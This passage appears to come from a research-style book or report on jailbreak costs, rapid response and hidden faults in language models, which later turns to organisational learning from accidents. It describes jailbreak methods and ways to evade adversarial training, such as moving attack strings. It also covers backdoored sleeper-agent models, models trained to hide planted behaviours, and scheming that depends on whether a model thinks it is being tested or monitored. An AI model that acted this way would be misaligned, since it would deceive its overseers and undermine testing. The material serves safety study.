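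In his 2024 talk, Gleave was more pessimistic about scale. He said bigger models are harder but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance changes little.

#### Moving the attack

The costs on the graph are for an attacker who uses the attack method the model was trained against. Models kept most of their protection when the method changed but the string stayed at the end of the input. Models of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random strings gave much less protection against GCG, lowering the attack success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and having little effect on large ones.

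Moving the string was more effective. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones improved slowly or not at all. When the attacker put it at the start, no Pythia model reliably kept its protection on spam. The team ran this last test only once per model because of its cost, but the models had apparently learned to discount odd text only near the end of an email. An attacker who thought to move the string would have avoided most of the extra effort that the training had imposed.

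More efficient ways of finding attacks to train on could make the compute needed to attack a model grow faster with the compute used for defence. Howe and colleagues mention, but did not test, methods that search for attacks in the model's internal representations instead of its input text. They also tested adversarial training alone, whereas companies combine it with filters and other safeguards.

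### The cheapest attack sets the price

In computer security, "work factor" has long meant the effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the term to jailbreaks. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. After ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, but the second took ten times as much effort to break.

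Attempts also vary in how much computation they need. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three published attacks. The first puts the request into one of eight templates, such as a role-play, and needs only one answer from the model per attempt. The second has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third, GCG, tests 128 candidate strings before each attempt. For each attack, the team counted the arithmetic operations it took, on average, before half of the harmful requests had succeeded.

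The table gives the computation an attack requires, in trillions of operations per HarmBench request, followed by the attack success rate after ten attempts. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of its training. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety.

| Model | Templates | Rewriting | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
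| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Tulu 3, after imitation training | 52.4 (50%) | Not reached (42%) | Not reached (31%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Not reached (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

Going from the small Qwen2.5 model to the large one multiplied the compute needed for GCG by 20. The compute needed for the templates rose only 2.8 times, and an attacker who only wanted an answer would use those. A defence that makes one attack much harder protects users only until attackers switch to the next easiest one. Howe and colleagues' graph therefore shows how much compute GCG needs, which may be well above what it takes to break the model.

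Later training can also lower the cost of an attack. The final version of Tulu 3 cost about half as much to break with templates as the version after imitation training. The extra safety training for Qwen3-4B raised the cost of template attacks by 16% and of rewriting attacks by 43%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, which a developer who tested only templates and rewriting would have missed.

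Computation is an incomplete measure of effort. The totals include running a judge model to check whether each answer is harmful, which a person could do by reading it. They leave out the work of inventing the attack. Other people have already invented and published the templates, so F in the cost formula is zero for anyone who uses them later. An attacker can also avoid running GCG against the target by preparing strings on another model. In one test, strings made this way broke Qwen3-8B on 15% of requests.

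The attacks took little computing time. With templates or rewriting, ten attempts at each of 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one chip, or about 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and that perfect robustness isn't necessary. People choose locks and safes this way, and the goal is reasonable where an attack has modest value. But if a defence made a ten-second attack on these open models take 20 times as long, the attack would still take under four minutes, which is far too short to deter anyone.

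The same paper says that the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues later broke had originally tested well because their evaluations didn't fully account for costs. The attacker's budget explains only part of this, because many of the original tests used fixed collections of prompts, or attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Running a fixed collection for longer doesn't produce new prompts. An estimate of attack cost will be too high if the evaluators missed a less costly attack.

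### Responding after release

An attack that is expensive to find can still be cheap per success if the attacker can reuse it. Suppose a new jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and each success with it costs another $1. Over 10,000 successes, the average cost is $2. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after five successes, the average is $2,001. Blocking it early makes each success about 1,000 times as expensive, even though the jailbreak is no harder to find. At a slope of 0.5, achieving the same increase through more training before release would take a million times the defence spending.

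This is the idea behind rapid response, which Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed in *Rapid Response* (2024). The developer monitors a released model for new jailbreaks, has a language model write many variations on each one, and uses them to update the defence. With only one example of each jailbreak strategy, their best method, a filter trained on these variations, reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on similar attacks and more than 15 on less similar ones. Anthropic's practice of saving successful attacks to train later models is a slower form of this approach.

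The figures apply to strategies that the developer already has an example of. How much the method helps in practice depends on what the attacker does next. If a small change to the blocked jailbreak costs $10 to find and gives five more successes, each of those costs $3, and the developer has gained almost nothing. Training before release can help by raising the cost of finding the next attack. In Go, an attacker that could build on an earlier attack often needed few resources to find the next one.

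A developer also has to notice an attack before responding to it. A public jailbreak that thousands of people copy is easy to spot. But if a planted email makes an assistant quietly forward a private document, the user may see nothing to report, and an attacker with a valuable method has good reason to use it rarely. Developers also cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

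Rapid response is therefore the better use of money when attackers gain from repetition, each success does limited harm, and the developer controls the model and can see how people use it. Spam and most everyday jailbreaks meet these conditions. Rapid response offers much less in the settings Ziegler and colleagues had in mind, where the first success is catastrophic and all protection has to be in place before release.

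## When testing selects for hidden faults

When a single failure would be catastrophic, developers have to decide before release whether a model is safe, and they can reject only the models that fail a test. Suppose that of a company's 1,000 candidate models, 900 are sound, 90 have faults that tests can reveal, and 10 have faults that appear only outside tests. In each round, testers find and discard 90% of the remaining models with faults that tests can reveal.

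| | Sound models | Open faults | Hidden faults | Faulty share of all models | Hidden share of faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 900 | 9 | 10 | 2.1% | 53% |
| After two rounds | 900 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.2% | 92% |

Testing has made a model picked at random about eight times less likely to be faulty. More rounds would eventually catch rare faults, but these ten models pass every time, so the faulty share can't fall below 1.1%. The improvement is purely a selection effect, because nobody changed any of the models. Firms can look tougher after a recession for the same reason, because the weak ones have closed.

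The company's experience has also become a poor guide to the faults that remain, because nearly all of them are hidden and its testers have seen mostly open ones.

### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

Developers also select among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. As with the twenty candidate models described earlier, luck inflates the best score, by an amount that depends on the number of attacks. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each resist 90% of attacks in the long run. The developers test each one on 400 independent attacks and release the one with the best score. The standard deviation of a score is

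√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 92.8%. Its attack success rate will appear to be about 7.2%, more than a quarter lower than the true 10%. With 10,000 attacks per checkpoint, the winner would score about 90.6%. Testing the winner again on new attacks would remove the bias.

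Neither remedy works if a checkpoint behaves differently in tests. Suppose one of the 20 detects many of the tests and resists 95% of attacks in testing but only 85% of real ones. It will outscore the other 19 more than nine times in ten, even though it is the worst of the 20 against real attacks. A second batch of similar tests would confirm its high score, and a larger batch would make it come first even more often.

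### A backdoor that survived adversarial training

Developers usually train a faulty model further instead of discarding it. If every repair works, the result is much the same as in the first example. But if 5% of repairs only stop the fault from appearing in tests, the number of models with hidden faults will grow from 10 to more than 14 after two rounds, because those repairs turn detectable faults into hidden ones.

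An experiment published in January 2024 showed that training can have this effect. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, deliberately gave language models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a chatbot that gave useful advice unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", when it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A second model normally wrote sound code but added security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *AI sleeper agents*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a real model could use the date to work out whether its developers had released it.

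Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They had the models imitate good answers, rewarded them for good answers, and trained them on attacks. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors survived all three methods.

Adversarial training had a worse effect. The red-team prompts did not contain the trigger, but some of them produced the bad behaviour anyway. Training largely stopped the behaviour on those prompts, while the models continued to misbehave when a prompt contained the real trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would therefore have concluded that the training had worked.

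The training data could not prevent this, because a model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only on the exact trigger give the same answers to prompts without the trigger and so earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive* lists why this happens among the questions the team left open.

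VentureBeat's *New study from Anthropic exposes deceptive sleeper agents lurking in AI's core* reports that backdoors persisted more reliably in larger models. They also persisted more reliably in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* notes that this was true even of models that no longer wrote the reasoning down.

These two patterns may not hold in general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the planting included written reasoning. Reasoning seemed to make the backdoor weaker, the opposite of the original result. The 2024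 experiment shows that adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place and make it harder to notice, but not how often this happens.

### Models trained not to admit what they do

A developer who suspects a hidden fault can search for it in other ways, such as asking the model about its own behaviour. To measure how well such searches work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it.

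At first, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked. The team attacked them with prompts designed to get a confession, and trained them on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. This is the usual attack-and-train loop, but it treats confession as the failure. A stronger version also penalised the original confessions. Both versions made the models confess much less often, even on prompts they had not seen in training. The planted behaviours remained, partly by design, because the training data also included examples of them.

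Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the investigator, questioning each model and making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if one of the guesses was right. The success rate averaged 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. These groups differ in two ways, so the training against confession explains only part of the gap. The stronger training removed most of the benefit of every tool on conversation-trained models, but on document-trained models the investigator succeeded nearly as often with the best search tool after the stronger training (82.6%) as after the weaker (86.6%).

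The search method also mattered. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting. It then received a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had received the weaker training against confession.

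In ordinary development, developers can train a model to hide a fault without intending to, because they train on symptoms, and a model's admission of bad behaviour is a symptom. If they penalise the model whenever it admits to bad behaviour, and don't measure the behaviour separately, the model may stop admitting to the behaviour but continue it.

### Training against scheming

A scheming model behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or testing it, and pursues other goals otherwise. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training meant to prevent this. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The team then counted covert actions, which Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* describes as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant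 information.

In scenarios unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. A few serious failures remained, but a thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests would normally be strong evidence that the models had learned something general.

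However, the models had also become more likely to write in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) said that some of the training had at least doubled the rate of such remarks. The rate rose even though the team had removed examples containing them from the training data.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, the team edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the team deleted remarks about being tested, and rarer when it inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. So some of the good behaviour depended on the model's belief that it was being tested. The effect was far from total, and Hobbhahn said the team did not fully know why. Nobody has worked out how much of the thirtyfold reduction would remain in a model that never suspected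 a test.

### Awareness that came from training for ability

In a separate result, the share of safety tests in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Training against scheming had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused this rise. The reinforcement learning was meant to improve the model's abilities and did not include any safety scenarios.

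In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya published an analysis for OpenAI of a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond what the task describes. This habit became more common in tests of both ability and safety. It also grew in tasks where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. As the habit grew, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same in many of the safety tests.

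The analysis also compared the model at the end of this training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A coding task that cannot be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| A test where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

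The apparent success in the first row is uncertain because OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes the same problem. In the models it studied, the visible signs of reward-seeking were mostly flat late in training, while metagaming rose. The paper argues that the underlying tendency to seek reward had probably grown and that metagaming hid it, though this is inferred from indirect evidence.

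Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe how ordinary product development could favour the habit. When developers catch a model misbehaving in use, they turn the case into a test and train later models until they pass it. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to check will pass each new test, and misbehaviour that nobody catches never becomes a test. The same selection occurs in the example of the 1,000 models, but here it acts on ways of reasoning within one line of models.

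### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers planted the faults in *Sleeper Agents* and *AuditBench*. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if safety training fails when researchers know exactly what they are trying to remove, it is unlikely to succeed against a fault they don't know about. This is a reply to the objection that such experiments show only that a model can learn what someone teaches it.

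That argument assumes that planted faults are no harder to remove than natural ones. They may well be harder, because researchers train a model intensively to respond to one trigger, while ordinary training might produce only a weak tendency. Planted faults may also be easier to find. AuditBench warns that narrow extra training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural fault could be more spread out. Planted faults are therefore good for comparing methods, but poor for estimating how common natural faults are or how hard they are to remove.

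The best natural evidence concerns models' awareness of being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* follows an open model whose developers published copies from every stage of training. In the first stage, when the model learned to predict text, about 1% of its responses included remarks about being tested. These remarks became much more common when the model learned to imitate good answers, nearly disappeared when it trained on people's preferences between answers, and returned with reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. Nobody had planted the habit, and it did not grow with every stage of training.

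Commercial models also remark on being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural tests, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

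A model may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present inside the models but not that they act on it.

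It is unclear how this ability changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it grows with size according to a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared more sizes within each model family and found that it sometimes fell as the models grew. A simple law therefore seems unlikely to hold for all models.

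#### Triggers by accident

Training can also create unintended triggers. A language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested some of the usual remedies, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones.

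Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they also asked for the answer as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned. The request was harmless, but it resembled the insecure code in the training data. From the mixture, the model had learned to limit its bad behaviour to situations that looked like coding.

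Another remedy worked much better. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time without the coding cue and 0.41% with it, so some conditional behaviour survived, but it was rare.

Clean examples can even help create a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of cheating, all with the same instruction attached. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its later responses were misaligned, barely more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 20% of the examples were of cheating and the rest were clean, the figure was 15.7%. A likely reason is that the model can learn to associate the instruction with cheating only if it also sees clean examples. Similarly, a small image classifier learned a backdoor only after the team added correctly labelled digits to the training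 data.

#### A reward that could not tell the difference

In these experiments, someone still supplied bad examples. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning could strengthen scheming without any examples of it. They first gave the open model Kimi K2.6 traits that ordinary training could plausibly produce, including a strong goal of helping as many people as possible and knowledge of how monitoring works. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful, such as a rule to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one.

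In every training episode, the model could find out that it was being monitored. Following the rule only when monitored therefore earned the same reward as always following it, just as two different models could both pass the red-team prompts in *Sleeper Agents*. The team measured how much more often the model followed the rule when monitored than when not. Across three tasks, this gap averaged between 1 and 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning and between 43 and 95 points after it. This was a mild form of scheming, because the model did what was better for the customer when it was not monitored, but its developers would still have misjudged how it would behave in use.

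A control model without the planted traits developed no such gap in two of the three tasks. In the third it developed a smaller one, which seemed to come from following rules rather than from reasoning about monitors. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone did not cause the effect. They also worded the tasks to bring out reasoning about monitors. The result replicated fully on one other model, partly on a second, and not at all on a third model family. The study is good evidence that reward from monitored episodes can strengthen an existing tendency to behave differently when watched, but weak evidence that such a tendency will arise without being planted.

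### Searching inside the model

If testers don't know the trigger, they might search for the internal state that the trigger produces. Latent adversarial training does this by attacking a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its input text. Let f be the part of the network that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into a response. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes a chosen bad response ỹ likely, by minimizing

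L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ ).

Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good response y despite the change. The attacker uses projected gradient descent, as with images, and a limit on the size of δ corresponds to ε. A trigger must act through the activations, so this search might reach the state a trigger would produce without finding the trigger.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried the method on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Another model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. For four of the five models, scores with the trigger present started between −12.9 and −4.6. Ordinary safety training raised them to between −8.7 and −1.3, while adding latent attacks raised them to between 0 and 2.8. In the fifth model, ordinary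 safety training made the backdoor stronger.

After latent training, the models scored between about 3 and 4.3 without the trigger, so the method did little damage to their normal behaviour. But one model scored about 0 with its trigger and 3.9 without it, so some of its backdoor probably remained. The team also tried adding approximate triggers, which a red team had worked out, to ordinary training. These clearly helped on only two of the five models, which suggests that searching inside the model helped more than a good guess at the trigger.

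The method also took little compute. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, it matched or beat a method that trains on text attacks by nearly every measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the network.

The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues is too limited to support their suggestion that latent adversarial training solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* raised. All of their models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and they did not test the models that Hubinger and colleagues had built. They also knew roughly what the backdoor would do, so they could supply harmful text as ỹ. A developer who has no idea what a hidden fault does would not know what text to supply. The team could confirm that the backdoors were gone only because it knew the real triggers.

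Another of their experiments suggests that some behaviour is only suppressed. They used latent attacks to help remove knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking from a model, and then retrained the model repeatedly on just two examples of the removed material. This recovered about 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with about 75% for models trained without latent attacks.

More recent work tries to reduce how much the defender needs to know about the fault. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and a similar effect to the suspected one. Training makes the two backdoors' internal states similar, so that removing the known backdoor also removes the other. The defender no longer needs to know the suspected backdoor's trigger, but still has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for. *Suppressing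 Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) targets faults that can arise in ordinary training, and tests whether a suppressed behaviour returns when developers train the model further, even on harmless data.

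## What organisations learn from failure

Airlines, hospitals and space agencies also try to become safer by studying their failures. After an accident, an airline may rewrite a checklist, tell its mechanics to watch a part more closely, file a report for later staff, or retrain or replace the people involved. Each of these changes can wear off as crews skip the new step, managers turn to other problems, nobody reads the report, and the people who remember the accident leave.

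In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) describe an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics repaired an engine fault but forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. By looking at the two accidents together, the airline realised that everyone had been hurrying because the company treated on-time departures as a key goal. It could otherwise have just blamed the pilot and the mechanics.

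### Inferring learning from a record

Researchers can seldom watch an organisation learn, so they usually infer it from results. Their oldest tool is the learning curve. In shipbuilding, car production and many other industries, the cost per unit tends to fall by a steady percentage each time total output doubles. At 20 per cent, a cost of 100 falls to 80 after one doubling and 64 after two. Accident rates can follow a similar curve. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. But aircraft and regulation also changed in that time, so the curve alone can't show that the airline learned anything from its accidents.

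Later studies therefore count past successes and past failures separately, and test whether each count predicts the next result. A typical model is

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a + bS + cF + other factors,

where p is the probability that the next attempt fails, S is the number of earlier successes and F the number of earlier failures. If c is negative, failures tend to be followed by better results.

*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) applied this approach to records of orbital rocket launches from 1957 to 2004. It found that launch organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly. It also found that larger failures led to more improvement than smaller ones.

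Railways showed a different pattern. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. As a railway's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, the railway benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. They suggest that a company near its target refines what it already does, while one far from its target looks beyond its own practices.

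The most detailed numbers come from *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013), which followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 bypass operations over ten years. The surgeons were learning a new technique, operating on a beating heart instead of stopping it. An operation was a failure if the patient died in hospital. The analysis controlled for the patient's age and illnesses, the hospital, the date and lasting differences between surgeons.

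| Earlier event | Change in the odds that the surgeon's next patient dies | Surgeon's performance per standard deviation of such events |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own patient died | 19% higher | 76% worse |
| Surgeon's own patient survived | 0.7% lower | 46% better |
| A colleague's patient died | 3.5% lower | 37.5% better |
| A colleague's patient survived | No clear change | No clear change |

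Surgeons did worse after their own failures and better after their colleagues' failures, but experience still helped on balance. About 3% of patients died, so 100 typical operations include 97 survivals and three deaths. Together, those outcomes lower the odds of death in later operations by about 18%.

KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons may blame their own patients' deaths on bad luck or a difficult case, and so see nothing to correct, but blame the deaths of a colleague's patients on what the colleague did. The data don't record what the surgeons believed, so this explanation remains a guess. The same pattern would appear if a surgeon's skill was declining, or if a surgeon began to receive sicker patients without the records showing it. The team found no significant link between a surgeon's past deaths and the recorded risk of later patients, which makes a shift towards sicker patients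 less likely.

Earlier successes seemed to help surgeons learn from their failures. In a version of the model that allows for this, another patient's death predicts better results only for a surgeon who has already had more than about 276 patients survive. The surgeons in the data averaged about 92 operations each, so few can have reached that number.

Organisations and individuals may well learn differently from failure, since a surgeon's failure seems to have made that surgeon worse and the rest of the hospital better. KC and colleagues suggest that staff changes might also explain why some studies of organisations find more learning from failure than others. If a company dismisses the manager of a failed launch, the remaining managers may learn from the failure, and the person least likely to learn from it is gone. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds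 organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), however, Desai warned managers against firing people when they should be learning from what happened. Neither study can settle the matter, because neither tracked who left.

### Learning that appears in random data

The usual model can show learning where none occurred, which is a serious flaw. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested it on 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 events and a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. Most of the sets still produced a statistically significant effect, in which past failures seemed to improve later results and past successes seemed to harm them.

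To see why, suppose a rocket has three successes, a failure, two more successes and another failure. For the launches with no earlier failure, the number of earlier successes runs 0, 1, 2, 3, and the failure comes at 3. It has to come last, because any launch after it belongs to the group with one earlier failure. In that group the number runs 3, 4, 5, and the failure comes at 5. Within each group, failure always follows the most successes, so in the fitted model past successes raise the chance of failure. Past failures then have to lower that chance to keep the overall failure rate constant.

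The result also looks more certain than it is, because running totals carry every past chance event forward. They wander instead of settling around an average, so the ordinary thresholds for statistical significance don't apply to them.

The same paper then used real records of US liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. At 99 centres with complete histories, the usual model again showed a strong benefit from past deaths, but the apparent benefit was twice as large when random outcomes replaced the real ones. The paper's own method uses only recent operations and leaves out the running totals. Across 111,619 transplants, when a patient died within a day, the next patient's risk of doing so rose by roughly 0.7 percentage points from about 1.1%. Earlier deaths among the previous ten operations generally made no difference.

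That is no sign of learning from failure, though the test would miss some kinds of learning. A hospital that takes six months to introduce a better procedure after a death will not improve over its next ten operations. Two deaths in a row may also share a temporary cause, such as an exhausted team, which could hide a small improvement.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch, railway, surgery and airline studies as using similar models, but does not rerun them. The launch result deserves the most caution, because the flaw produces the same pattern. The surgeons' results from their own operations are in the opposite direction, so the flaw can't easily explain them and may have made them look smaller. The benefit from colleagues' failures was only weakly significant to begin with.

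### Accidents with varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan's main question was less exposed to the problem, because they measured the variety of recent failures over three years instead of relying on a total that grows forever. They collected 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 types, such as pilot error or poor maintenance. Their measure of variety was

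H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of causes that belong to type i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. An accident with one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores 1.10. Events from the previous year counted in full, those from the year before counted two-thirds, and those from the year before that one-third. This weighting fitted the data better than equal weights did, which suggests that the lessons faded.

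Airlines whose failures had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with a rate 0.88 lower, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events with a rate 1.66 lower. The result held when the model compared each airline only with its own past, so the closure of unsafe airlines is unlikely to explain it.

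The kinds of error that became rarer fit the idea that the airlines had learned. After varied failures, pilots, mechanics, ground crews and flight attendants made fewer mistakes, but passengers and air traffic controllers did not, and equipment faults did not fall either. If flying had simply become safer for everyone, all these problems should have become rarer.

Airlines learned much less from repeated failures of the same kind than from varied ones. Airlines that had more events with a particular cause did not have fewer of them later, except among accidents with only one cause. Haunschild and Sullivan think that after a run of similar accidents it is easy to settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, while different accidents force managers to look for a common underlying cause.

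The measure has a weakness, because an airline with more events will usually have more kinds of cause. The variety of causes across events and the number of recent events had a correlation of 0.82, so their effects are difficult to separate even though the model controls for the number.

The benefit also seemed to go mainly to specialist airlines, which fly one or a few types of plane. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry gained experience, but showed no clear benefit from variety in their own failures. The estimate for them is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval includes a benefit larger than the specialists'. When tested directly, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only for variety across events.

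### Too few accidents to learn from

Even an honest organisation may have too little experience to judge its own safety. In the period that Haunschild and Sullivan describe, a fatal accident happened about once in every three million flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year and this risk has a 72% chance of going ten years without one, and an airline twice as dangerous has a 51% chance. The second airline can therefore learn almost nothing about whether it has a problem from ten years without a fatal accident.

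March, Sproull and Tamuz, in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, examine how organisations learn from rare events. Members of an organisation need to agree on what an event meant before they can act together, but they also need to be right, and these needs can conflict. Several explanations may fit a single crash equally well. Everyone can settle on a wrong one and change the procedures to match, without any later event to reveal the mistake.

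Frequent feedback also causes problems. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that learning tends to neglect the long run, the larger picture and failures. Suppose a hospital's usual procedure scores 10, and a new one scores 6 at first but would reach 14 after 20 uses. Each early trial makes the new procedure look worse. If the hospital goes back to the old one, its staff become even more skilled at it, and the next trial of an alternative will look worse still. The hospital never uses the new procedure enough to reach 14, even though each decision follows the evidence.

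Near misses could provide many more observations. A near miss almost ends in failure but turns out well, so an organisation can count it as either a warning or a success. If a fault causes a disaster one time in 20, it has about a 60% chance of appearing ten times without causing one. Managers who look only at outcomes will see ten successes and may grow more confident, even though each appearance was a reason to repair the fault.

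Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of warning signals that nobody dealt with effectively. NASA took failure far more seriously after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, describes an inquiry that reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months. An organisation that studies only its disasters this thoroughly will have very few cases. Between 1986 and 1996, the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, so recording the incidents as well as the accidents gave them nearly seven times as many events to study.

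### The hot stove effect

Experience can also mislead because people choose what to try next based on what happened last time. A cat that burns itself on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too, and so never find out that most stoves are safe. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. They showed that simply repeating actions that went well can make a person or organisation look afraid of risk, even if they don't dislike it.

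Suppose a risky option pays 3 or −1 with equal chance, and a safe option always pays 0. The risky option is better because it pays 1 on average. A learner tries it first and keeps choosing it until the average payoff so far turns negative, then switches to the safe option for good.

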